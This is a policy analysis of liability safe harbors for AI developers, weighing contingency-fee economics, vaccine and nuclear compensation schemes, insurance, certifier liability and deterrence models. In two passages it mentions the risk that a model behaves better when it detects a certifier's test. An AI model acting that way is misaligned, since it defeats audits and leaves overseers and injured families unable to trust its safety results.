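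This argument is right about negligence, but it understates what people would lose in product liability claims, which don't depend on whether the developer was careful. California's original defense covered those claims too, so it would have defeated some valid ones even if every certifier's standard had been excellent. But juries sometimes blame companies that did nothing wrong, so part of the money that plaintiffs lose to a shield is money that careful developers should not have had to pay.

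The coalition of CITED (the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity was more concerned with who should bear the cost of careless design. It wrote that the shield would harm "innocent victims". The defense covered only claims for personal injury and property damage, so some of the harms the coalition listed, such as voter manipulation and discrimination, were largely outside the bill. The families of the passengers in the coalition's drone example would have lost the right to sue, but a job applicant rejected by a biased model would probably have kept it.

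Tech Equity would also reverse the usual burden of proof. Under its published principles, which the committee quoted, developers, vendors and deployers would have to prove that their tools do not cause harm.

The original SB 813 could have undercut a new right to sue, as the committee's example of a companion chatbot that encourages a user's suicide shows. SB 243, which has since become law, covers chatbots that act as a user's friend or partner. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets a person injured by a violation recover damages and attorney's fees. Families with modest damages would have lost the most, because the right to fees lets people bring claims that would otherwise be too small to pay for a lawyer.

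The Senate floor analysis of January 2026 still listed Consumer Attorneys and the three coalition groups as opponents, although McNerney deleted the presumption that month. Staff may have carried the names over from 2025. All four groups were off the list of opponents by July 2026 and were still absent from the last list, dated August 30 in CalMatters' database. None of them was ever listed as a supporter.

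The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026), a member of the coalition, has since raised related objections to two chatbot bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, which would require audits but contain no safe harbor. It complained that the bills seemed to require companies to assess psychological harm only if it was "severe", and asked whether anyone would accept that limit on a toy manufacturer's liability. It also wanted the assessments to cover the risk that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

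Both complaints would be more serious if a certificate also blocked lawsuits. Under California's original defense, a certificate based only on tests for severe harm would have defeated a child's claim for a lesser injury. Ohio's presumption avoids that problem because it is limited to verified risks. But if a model had behaved well only because it detected the certifier's test, an Ohio family could not rebut the presumption by proving that the test hadn't worked. The family would need to show misconduct, such as the developer knowing of the weakness and not disclosing it.

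### When a lawyer will take the case

Few injured people can pay a lawyer by the hour for several years. Most hire one for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the lawyer recovers, or nothing if the case fails. They can therefore sue only if a lawyer considers their case a reasonable investment.

Suppose the lawyer's fee is one third of the award, and taking the case to a verdict costs the lawyer $600,000 in staff time, expert witnesses and other expenses. A win would bring a fee of $2 million. The lawyer breaks even at a 30 percent chance of winning, because 30 percent of $2 million is $600,000.

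| Size of the claim | Chance of winning | Lawyer's average fee | Lawyer's average profit or loss | Does the lawyer take it? | Family's average recovery after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 50% | $1 million | $400,000 profit | Yes | $2 million |
| $6 million | 25% | $500,000 | $100,000 loss | No | Nothing |
| $3 million | 50% | $500,000 | $100,000 loss | No | Nothing |
| $12 million | 25% | $1 million | $400,000 profit | Yes | $2 million |

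If a presumption cuts the family's chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent, its average recovery from the developer falls from $2 million to nothing. At 25 percent, the family has no lawyer willing to go to trial, so the developer has no reason to offer a settlement. Halving the chance of winning would halve the offer only if the family still had such a lawyer.

With these costs, the smallest claim worth taking is $1.8 million divided by the chance of winning. By lowering that chance from 50 to 25 percent, the presumption would raise the minimum from $3.6 million to $7.2 million and eliminate every claim between those amounts, including the hypothetical family's. Lawyers would already have turned down claims below $3.6 million. Because damages include lost earnings, the eliminated claims will tend to involve people who earned little, such as retired people, children and low-paid workers.

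The family would lose much less if the court treated the certificate only as evidence. If hearing about an audit made the jury more sympathetic to the developer, and the family's chance of winning fell from 50 to 40 percent, the lawyer would still take the case, but the family's average recovery would fall by a fifth, to $1.6 million.

The 30 percent cutoff is approximate. Many fee agreements let lawyers deduct their expenses from a winning award before the client is paid. If half of the $600,000 were such expenses, the lawyer would break even at about 26 percent. Early settlement matters more. A lawyer who spent $200,000 and then settled for $1.5 million would make $300,000, even on a case with only a 25 percent chance at trial. But a developer has less reason to offer that much if it knows the lawyer would lose money by going to trial. Lawyers also want to be paid for risk and years of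 waiting, so many would turn down a case that would only just break even.

Victims who can share costs can bring suits with a lower chance of winning. Suppose ten families have $3 million claims over the same defect, and their lawyer spends $600,000 on the common evidence and $100,000 on each family. The total cost is $1.6 million and the possible fees are $10 million. If the families win or lose together, the lawyer needs only a 16 percent chance of winning to break even. A presumption that cut their chance to 25 percent would not stop this suit, although it would stop any of the ten families from suing alone. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco could benefit from sharing costs this way, but a person with an unusual injury could not.

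### What a lawsuit provides besides money

If the hypothetical family obtained the engineers' test results in discovery and the documents became public, other people who rely on the model would also learn of the danger. Something similar happened after Brooke Melton died in a 2010 car crash in Georgia. Her parents sued General Motors, and their lawyer and an engineering expert found that the company had changed its ignition switch without changing the part number. General Motors began recalling cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

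Discovery does not always inform the public, because judges often let companies keep documents confidential and a settlement can prevent a family from discussing what it found. Still, a lawyer who has seen the evidence in one case knows what to ask for in the next one.

Certifiers' public reports would not replace discovery. Under the California law as signed, a certifier's annual report must summarize its standards and methods and describe changes in its governance, funding and application, according to the text at GovBuddy. The law does not require the report to include test results for any particular model, and the certifier can redact trade secrets. The original bill would have required certifiers to publish aggregated information and keep their documents for ten years. Those documents might have contained what the family needed, but the family could normally have demanded them only if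 its lawsuit reached discovery.

A safe harbor that ends cases early also gives courts fewer chances to decide what developers owe. Judge Conway's product ruling in *Garcia* came on a motion to dismiss, the stage at which a valid certificate might have ended the case. Settlements also prevent precedent, and they end many more cases than a safe harbor would, but usually only after at least one side has had to take the claim seriously. If every leading developer held a certificate, courts might go years without ruling on what reasonable care in training a model requires. That would also hurt plaintiffs suing uncertified developers, who would have no decisions to rely on.

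Plaintiffs would also lose leverage in settlement talks. If the invented developer expected to spend $1 million defending a case that it had an even chance of losing, the case would cost it $4 million on average, and it would save money by settling for anything less. If a $100,000 motion was almost certain to end the case, the developer would have little reason to offer much more than that. It would also no longer need to pay to keep the engineers' test results private. Families sometimes use their leverage to get a safety change or an explanation rather than more money, and they would find it harder to bargain for those too.

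### Claims against companies with less money

When a safe harbor protects only the developer, injured people will sue the deployer instead. California's AB 316 bars both developers and deployers from defending themselves by blaming an AI system's autonomy. LCW's *AB 316* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, warns that employers may be liable when AI discriminates against workers or applicants.

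Suing the deployer works well if the deployer has enough money. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after he had traveled. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The passenger represented himself and won about 800 Canadian dollars, which the airline could easily pay.

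Even if the hypothetical app company's insurer paid its full $1 million, the family would have about $667,000 after a one-third fee, a ninth of its loss. If the developer were protected from liability, the family would get no more than that unless the legislature also created a compensation fund.

The loss can be large even when the deployer is solvent. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court let a manufacturer reduce the non-economic damages it owed by the share of fault assigned to the plaintiff's employer, even though the plaintiff could not sue the employer. Suppose a solvent hospital chain had offered the health app, $4 million of the family's $6 million loss was non-economic, and the jury put 75 percent of the fault on the protected developer. If a court applied the same rule, the hospital would owe all $2 million of the economic losses but only a quarter of the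 non-economic losses, for a total of $3 million. The safe harbor would cost the family the remaining $3 million.

A drafter could prevent this by making deployers pay the protected developer's share, but that would mostly move the unfairness from the family to a hospital that used the model exactly as instructed.

### How far the replies go

Defenders of safe harbors can point out that most injured people never sue. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. If AI injuries are similar, the great majority of victims would not lose an award or settlement because of a safe harbor.

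That reply addresses the loss of compensation for people who would not have sued, but not the loss of discovery or precedent, which can benefit people who never hire a lawyer. For example, General Motors' fund accepted 124 death claims, far more than the number of lawsuits that had exposed the defect. The medical figure may also be a poor guide to AI. Patients often cannot tell that a doctor made a mistake, while a chatbot user's family may find the fatal advice on the user's phone. But a fraud victim may never learn that the criminal used a model.

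Another reply is that many blocked claims would have failed anyway. The Harvard study supports this too, because most of the patients who filed claims had records that showed no negligent injury. A family with a 20 percent chance of winning would not find a lawyer under the assumptions above, so a safe harbor would not reduce what it recovers from the developer. If a lawyer did take a hopeless case, a safe harbor would spare both sides the expense.

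But nobody can reliably identify the weak claims at the start. The invented family might seem to have a 50 percent chance of winning when it files and a 90 percent chance once its lawyer has read the engineers' test results. A safe harbor that ends the case before discovery would treat it the same as a case in which the developer had tested carefully and found nothing. The reply is therefore convincing for a presumption that applies only after discovery, but much less convincing for an immunity or a defense that a judge applies immediately.

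The Civil Justice Association of California (CJAC), which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, is more worried about the cost of litigation. It warns that new AI liability would become the "next lawsuit gold rush", slow innovation and enrich trial lawyers. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. If the invented family wins $6 million, its lawyer keeps $2 million, and the developer also pays its own lawyers. Consumer Attorneys' members earn those fees, so they have a financial interest in opposing safe harbors. But a lawyer who risks $600,000 on each case has a strong reason to reject weak ones. A surge in lawsuits is more likely where claims are cheap to bring or where a statute awards fees. A legislature worried about those suits could limit the fees without protecting developers from expensive claims over deaths.

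Ball would address this by limiting the safe harbor to misuse. People hurt while using a model normally would then lose almost nothing to the safe harbor. The invented family would keep its claim against the developer, its right to discovery and its leverage in settlement talks, and courts would keep setting precedent in similar cases. Most of the suicide cases would probably survive too, if the statute defined misuse narrowly.

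This answer does not help victims of another person's misuse. They never chose to use the model, and the person who attacked them may be in prison, unable to pay or, as in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, dead. A misuse shield may not cost these victims much, since their claims may already be weak if courts find that the developer owed them no duty. But the 37 Tumbler Ridge claims share most of their evidence, so they can be worth bringing together even when the chance of winning is too low for one family to sue alone. A misuse shield would probably block all of them.

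## Providing another route to compensation

A legislature that takes away people's right to sue can give them another way to be paid. Congress has done this for people injured by vaccines, who must claim from a fund before they can sue a manufacturer. Victims of nuclear accidents can still sue, and the law requires insurance and a pool of industry money to cover their awards up to a ceiling. Both schemes are decades old, so drafters can check their results.

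### The vaccine program

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business. An injured person files a petition against the federal health secretary, and a court official called a special master decides it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains. Manufacturers pay for the program through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. The program's fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, according to Rizek's *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (2025).

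Petitioners don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If their injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, they must show a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) calls this "much less burdensome" than a lawsuit.

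The program also pays petitioners' lawyers, even in most losing cases, and forbids them to take a share of the award. This makes it much easier to find a lawyer for a small claim than it is in court. The average award in fiscal 2025 was about $138,000, and no lawyer who expected to spend $600,000 on a trial would take a case of that size on contingency.

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions, of which 13,310 had led to compensation and 13,360 to dismissal, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the program. The program now compensates a larger share of petitions than these totals suggest. About a third of the dismissals came in fiscal 2011 and 2012, when the court was clearing thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 awards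 among the 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025, or 85 percent.

Petitioners to the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program are much more likely to be paid when the cause of their injury is clear. Among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided, the program paid 86 percent of those over flu vaccines and 25 percent of those over the HPV vaccine. Many flu petitions allege a shoulder injury from the needle, which is on the program's list of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, while many HPV petitions allege conditions that are not on the list and have other possible causes.

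The program is slower than Congress intended. Special masters are supposed to decide within 240 days, but HRSA reports an average of two to three years. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found an average of five and a half years for petitions filed since 1999, or three and a half without the autism cases. The Congressional Budget Office economists Beider and Elliott (2003) report in *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability* that injury cases that reached a verdict in large counties in 1996 took 22 months on average, although about half of those were over car accidents. Rizek's claim that petitions still move faster than other tort claims is therefore doubtful as a general statement.

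A petitioner who has waited more than 240 days for a decision from the federal vaccine injury program can withdraw and sue the manufacturer, subject to limits on the kinds of claim allowed. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over its HPV vaccine, most of them after going through the program, and one lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions. The right to leave protects people from a fund that is slow or pays too little, but it also means manufacturers can't rely on the fund to keep them out of court. An AI developer would value a safe harbor less if injured people could leave its compensation fund in the same way.

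The program does not limit total awards, but it pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress set both amounts in 1986, and inflation has since cut their value by about two thirds. Under these rules, the family in the health-app case would get roughly $250,000 for its $6 million loss. That is far less than the $2 million a lawsuit was worth to them with an even chance of success, but much more than the nothing they would get if a safe harbor had left them without a lawyer.

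A fund can also pay almost nobody. COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate federal program for emergency medical products, whose manufacturers have nearly complete immunity from lawsuits. People have one year to file, the program does not pay their lawyers, and agency officials rather than a court decide the claims. By June 1, 2026, the program had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). In fiscal 2025 it committed $6 million to claims and $19 million to administration. Some of the rejected claims were surely weak, and many lacked medical records, but claimants without lawyers are also less likely to produce the right ones. A bill that offers injured people "a compensation fund" could create a program like either of these.

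### How much of the money reaches victims

Ball uses the vaccine program as evidence against tort law, writing that victims receive roughly half of the money in tort litigation but an estimated 85 percent in the vaccine program. Both figures appear to come from Beider and Elliott's primer, and they measure different things.

Of each dollar the tort system cost in 2001, 46 cents went to plaintiffs, 19 cents to their lawyers, 14 cents to defense costs and 21 cents to insurers' overhead. For the vaccine program, Beider and Elliott divided the government's administrative costs by the program's total spending and got 15 percent. The other 85 percent is everything the fund paid on claims, including the fees of petitioners' lawyers. The two economists warned that the comparison was "not entirely apt" because it left out spending on claimants' lawyers.

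Official figures for fiscal 2025 allow a fairer comparison. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (White House, 2026) shows that running the program cost $48 million, split among the court, HRSA and the Justice Department. According to HRSA, the fund paid $142.9 million to petitioners and $63.8 million to lawyers.

| Share of each dollar | Tort system, 2001 | Vaccine program, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
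| Injured people | 46 cents | 56 cents |
| Their lawyers | 19 cents | 25 cents |
| Defense, insurance and administration | 35 cents | 19 cents |

The program's advantage is therefore about 10 cents on the dollar, rather than the 35 that Ball's figures suggest. Ball's number was more accurate when the economists calculated it, because in the early 2000s lawyers received only about 5 percent of what the fund paid out. Including their fees would have lowered the 85 percent to about 80. Since fiscal 2003 the average award has fallen from about $1.3 million to $138,000, but a small claim still needs medical records and often an expert. An AI fund that mostly handled modest injuries would probably have costs similar to the program's in 2025.

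No adjustment can make the two columns fully comparable. Tort spending covers establishing who was at fault, which the vaccine program skips. It also pays for discovery of the defendant's files, and the vaccine program offers little of that because the manufacturer is not a party. The figures support the claim that a no-fault fund spends less on getting money to people. They don't show that victims get more, since an efficient fund can still pay only $250,000 for a death.

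### The nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry can owe for an accident and requires it to have the money ready. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. With a 5 percent surcharge, the total comes to about $16.3 billion.

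The first layer is fairly cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million for a one-reactor site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens, and then each owes at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the whole amount.

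Victims of a nuclear accident claim compensation through the courts. After a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner must give up most of its legal defenses, and victims mainly have to prove that the release harmed them, which can still be very hard. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But about 2,000 residents also sued over cancers and other illnesses, and federal courts rejected the test cases because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses. The litigation ended in 2003, and insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs.

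If damage exceeds the ceiling, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Price-Anderson Act does not specify where the money would come from. The act has a good record on small accidents, but no American accident has used up even the first layer, so it is untested on large ones. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The American ceiling for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, so victims would depend on Congress for nearly half of their losses.

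### Four designs for AI

Several of the AI proposals require less than either federal scheme. Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act mainly require developers to publish documents, rather than carry insurance or pay into a fund. A plaintiff cannot overcome Ohio's presumption by showing that the developer is unable to pay.

A legislature could attach a compensation scheme to a safe harbor in at least four ways. The table applies each to the invented family and to a disaster with 100,000 deaths. The vaccine fund's balance and the nuclear insurance requirement are real figures, but the $1 billion in the last row is invented. All amounts are before legal fees.

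| Design | Who pays | What the family must prove | Most the family could get | After 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with the vaccine program's rules | All developers, through a levy | The model's answer caused the death | About $250,000 | $4.7 billion covers 18,800 deaths |
| $500 million of compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer | Carelessness or a defect, as now | $6 million | $5,000 per death |
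| Right to sue a careless certifier | The certifier and its insurer | A proper audit would have prevented the death | $6 million, if the certifier has it | Very little |
| Protection only after the developer has paid out $1 billion | The developer | Carelessness or a defect, as now | $6 million | $10,000 per death |

### A fund paid for by developers

A levy could be a share of revenue or a charge on computing. Developers would pass much of it on to customers, as vaccine makers do. The legislature would have to choose between generous awards and keeping the fund solvent. At $6 million per death, the vaccine program's balance would cover awards for about 780 deaths.

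The fund would work best for injuries with an obvious cause. A vaccine is a single event in a medical record, and doctors know many of its side effects and when they appear. An AI injury list could include some comparable cases. For instance, the fund could presume causation if a chat log shows that a model recommended a dose above the safe maximum and the user took it within two days. The fund would probably pay the hypothetical family without a hearing.

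A claim over a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would be more like the HPV petitions, because the person may have been ill already and experts would disagree about how much the chatbot contributed. Legislators could put such deaths on the list anyway, but the scheme would pay for some in which the chatbot played no part. If legislators left such deaths off the list, a no-fault scheme would still need long hearings about causation.

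A common fund would clearly help victims of misuse who don't know which company's model a criminal used. They could claim compensation without identifying the developer, as long as they could show that an AI model contributed to the harm. Most victims could not find out by themselves whether one had, so the fund's officials would need the power to demand chat logs from developers.

Copying Price-Anderson's second layer, in which companies pay only after an accident, would be risky for AI. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. If there were six frontier developers, each would owe $2.5 billion to raise the same amount, possibly just as the disaster was driving customers away from all of them. Reactor owners face less of this risk because people still need electricity the day after an accident. A fund for AI should therefore collect at least a good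 part of its money in advance.

### Compulsory insurance

Requiring developers to carry liability insurance as a condition of certification can easily fail to compensate injured plaintiffs, because the insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. If a safe harbor bars a plaintiff's claim, the developer owes nothing and neither does its insurer. For the insurance to pay, the statute would have to leave the developer liable up to the policy limit and protect it only above that.

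Insurance would probably do more for victims if deployers had to carry it too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes liability insurance for AI tools that give legal advice. The providers are often young companies that can advise thousands of users at little cost but could not pay for one systematic error. The app company in the invented case, with $1 million of coverage, has the same problem. Insurance would spread the loss over all users through premiums, which would rise for providers that made more mistakes.

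AI injuries are difficult to insure because many may happen at once. Car accidents happen more or less independently, so an insurer can predict how many it will pay for in a year. One bad update to a widely used model could cause hundreds of apps to give the same wrong drug dose on the same day. An insurer that covered many of those apps could run out of money.

Insurers have been moving to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Because the exclusions are optional, a company has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered. If the app company's policy contained one, the family could lose even the $1 million.

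Some specialist firms now insure AI risks. Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. Neither product shows that insurers would sell a frontier developer $500 million of coverage for harm to strangers. A statute that made insurance compulsory should forbid AI exclusions in the required policy. It should also let developers deposit their own money instead of buying insurance, since otherwise insurers could prevent anyone from being certified by refusing to sell coverage.

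### Suing the certifier

Making certifiers liable would address the trial lawyers' complaint about poor standards. If a certifier approved a medical model without testing its answers about doses, an injured person who lost the claim against the developer could sue the certifier instead. California's original bill relied on the threat of revoking a certifier's state designation, which would not compensate injured people.

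Courts have sometimes allowed such suits without a special statute. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that had the magazine's seal of approval. She had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes, but the user of the health app had probably never heard of the developer's certifier. A statute should therefore let victims sue without showing that they relied on the certificate.

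Injured plaintiffs may have only the certifier left to sue. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone and collapsed in 2010. Thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified its quality controls. In 2021, after about a decade of litigation, a Paris appeals court upheld a finding that the firm had been negligent.

This design leaves two gaps. First, the developer in the invented case hid the dosing errors, so a careful certifier might have missed them, and the family would then have no claim against it. To sue the developer, they would need the safe harbor to have an exception for concealment. Second, AI certifiers are likely to be nonprofits or small companies, and one that earns $2 million from an audit can't pay for 100 deaths. Unlimited liability could also drive away careful certifiers. Requiring certifiers to carry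 insurance, and limiting their liability to the insured amount, would give victims a smaller claim that they could collect.

### Protection above a sum already paid

The fourth design works like a damages cap, except that the developer is protected only after it has paid victims the fixed amount. With a threshold of $1 billion, the hypothetical family could sue as it can now, and the safe harbor would take effect only in disasters that killed more than about 166 people. A developer that went bankrupt after paying $200 million would not be protected. Requiring developers to put the money in trust before they release a model would make payment even more certain.

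If courts paid claims from a fixed sum in the order they arrived, the money could run out before people with slow or uncertain injuries were paid. Someone poisoned in a chemical attack, for example, might need years to learn how ill they were. Price-Anderson addresses this by requiring a court-approved plan for dividing the money once payments exceed 15 percent of the funds. An AI statute could copy that rule and hold back a share for later claims.

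None of the four designs comes close to covering $600 billion in losses. Only a government could pay for most of that, and legislators should specify in the statute whether it will. Under Price-Anderson, victims would not know until Congress decided after the accident.

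## Working out what a shield does to a developer's precautions

A compensation fund pays families only after someone has died, so a legislature also needs to know whether a safe harbor would make accidents more likely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought SB 813's original defense would, because companies with immunity have less reason to be careful. The effect on a particular developer depends on how much it now spends on safety for fear of lawsuits and how much a certifier would make it spend instead.

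### The Hand rule and a $10 million safeguard

Economists usually begin with *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was aboard. To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on it, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under what lawyers now call the Hand rule, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution when B is less than P × L. If the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident but not eliminate it, the rule compares its burden with the expected harm it would prevent.

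Suppose a further safeguard would cost a developer $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $40 million to $20 million a year. Because the safeguard costs less than the $20 million in expected harm it prevents, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under the Hand rule.

The developer, though, compares the safeguard's $10 million cost with its own savings. If it expects to pay 80 percent of any harm, the safeguard saves it $16 million, so it buys the safeguard. If it expects to pay 10 percent, the safeguard saves it only $2 million, so it doesn't. Liability alone gives the developer enough reason to buy only when it expects to pay more than half of the harm. A complete shield would therefore remove the incentive for a developer that expects to pay 80 percent, but wouldn't change the decision of one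 that expects to pay 10 percent.

The 50 percent threshold assumes that the developer would pay the same share of the harm with or without the safeguard, which is roughly how strict liability works. Negligence law can give a stronger incentive, because a developer that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and should owe nothing. Spending $10 million would then save the developer its share of the whole $40 million, which is worthwhile if that share is more than a quarter. But juries make mistakes in both directions, so the real threshold is probably between a quarter and a half. The developer that expects to pay a tenth doesn't buy the safeguard under either rule.

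A partial shield can have the same effect as a complete one. If the threshold is 50 percent, a presumption that halved the plaintiffs' chance of winning would reduce the first developer's share from 80 to 40 percent, and the developer would stop buying the safeguard. A shield limited to misuse would have the same result if misuse accounted for half of the harm that the safeguard prevents.

Exceptions for gross negligence or recklessness preserve developers' incentive to take cheap, obvious precautions. A developer that skips a $100,000 test that would prevent $20 million of expected harm might well be grossly negligent, but skipping the $10 million safeguard looks more like ordinary negligence, which nearly every proposed shield would excuse.

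### Lawsuits and safety rules together

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation as ways to make companies careful. In the model that Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out, a company facing only lawsuits chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and q is the chance that victims sue. The last term is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y. A startup worth $800 million that was certain to be sued over the $2 billion disaster would pay at most 40 percent of the harm. The safeguard would save the startup only $8 million, so the startup wouldn't buy it.

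A regulator can require the safeguard even if no one would sue or the company couldn't pay damages. But in Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Under that standard, the safer companies spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones spend too little.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would face suit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, some of these favor liability and others favor regulation. Developers generally know their own models best, which favors liability, although a government may know more about terrorists' plans, and a certifier that audits several developers may notice a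 flaw they share. Lawsuits also cost nothing until someone is hurt, while audits cost money every year. But there are two reasons to have safety rules as well as liability: the harm from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, and a fraud victim may never learn that a model was involved.

In Shavell's 1983 model, regulation and liability can work together. In a numerical example, companies could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If regulation were the only control, the best standard would make every company spend $86.12 on care. If companies also faced lawsuits, the best standard would depend on how effective those lawsuits were.

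| Company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best required spending | Companies that spend more than required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Nearly all |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | About three-quarters |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | None |

When lawsuits are effective, the regulator can set a fairly low standard because most companies will exceed it. A shield would then remove all the care above the standard. In the last row, lawsuits are too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so a shield would not reduce safety.

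In this example, a certifier's standard of $70 may be right if lawsuits remain available, but it should rise to $86.12 if certification blocks them. A certificate that protects a developer in court should therefore be harder to earn than one that only serves as evidence, and ordinary industry practice will usually be too low a standard for it.

Ball would answer that a private certifier could know much more about each developer than Shavell's regulator does, and could adjust its demands accordingly. That is a real advantage, but courts have one too. Shavell explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts can examine a company's conduct in more detail because they do so only after someone is hurt. After the death in the health-app case, the family's lawyer might spend several hundred thousand dollars on the dosing tests alone, but no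 certifier could spend that much on every way a general-purpose model might fail.

The best economic argument for a shield is in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013). When courts make errors, careful companies face unpredictable costs and may abandon useful activities. For example, suppose a new model would earn a careful developer $30 million, give customers $100 million in benefits, and cause $20 million of unavoidable harm. If the developer expected $40 million in mistaken verdicts and legal fees, it would not release the model, even though the release would make society $110 million better off. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes block liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

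Their argument supports a shield when much of a product's benefit goes to people other than its maker and courts are bad at telling careful companies from careless ones. AI may meet the first condition. Courts have decided too few cases involving AI developers for anyone to measure how often they make mistakes, and a legislature would also need to know whether certifiers make fewer mistakes than courts do.

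### When the standard becomes a ceiling

The Senate Judiciary Committee compared the original SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have set a floor by requiring developers of powerful models to have safeguards. In the committee's view, SB 813 was "setting a ceiling" because developers would do just enough to stay certified.

A standard works as a floor if a developer still benefits from exceeding it, but becomes a ceiling when extra care costs money and brings the developer nothing. The result for the $10 million safeguard depends on whether the certifier requires it.

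| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay without a shield | No shield | Full shield, safeguard required | Full shield, safeguard not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Buys it | Buys it | Doesn't buy it |
| 10% | Doesn't buy it | Buys it, if it seeks certification | Doesn't buy it |

A strict certifier could thus make people safer where tort law is weakest. But certification is voluntary in most of these proposals, and a developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm has an expected liability of only $4 million. Avoiding that liability would not justify spending $10 million on a safeguard to get certified, unless the certificate also brought in customers.

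Using the standard as a ceiling on precautions is most harmful for safeguards the certifier didn't know about. If researchers published a safeguard in March and the certifier updated its standard the next January, a developer facing lawsuits would have a reason to adopt it in March, since a jury could ask why it hadn't, while a shielded developer could wait ten months. A certifier can shorten the delay by requiring developers to adopt effective new safeguards within a set time, but somebody has to decide which ones are effective.

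### Customers and the fear of decertification

An accident can damage a developer's reputation as well as expose it to lawsuits. Frontier developers want to sell AI systems to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses, and Ball expects them to depend heavily on their reputations. He thinks an official certificate could influence developers more than an ordinary government fine would.

In the example, the safeguard prevents one disaster per hundred years on average. A developer will pay $10 million a year for it if a disaster would cost the developer more than $1 billion, counting damages, lost sales and anything else. If it expected to lose $1.2 billion in sales, it would buy the safeguard even with complete immunity. If it expected to lose $600 million in sales, it would buy the safeguard only if it also expected more than $400 million in damages, so a shield that cut expected damages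 below that amount would lead it not to buy.

Reputation probably protects customers better than it protects strangers. A hospital will stop buying a model that gives its patients the wrong doses, but it may not care much whether criminals use the same model for fraud. Customers also can't respond to a failure unless they find out about it. A shield that ends lawsuits before discovery would keep some of the worst evidence private, so it could weaken the pressure that reputation puts on developers as well as the pressure from liability.

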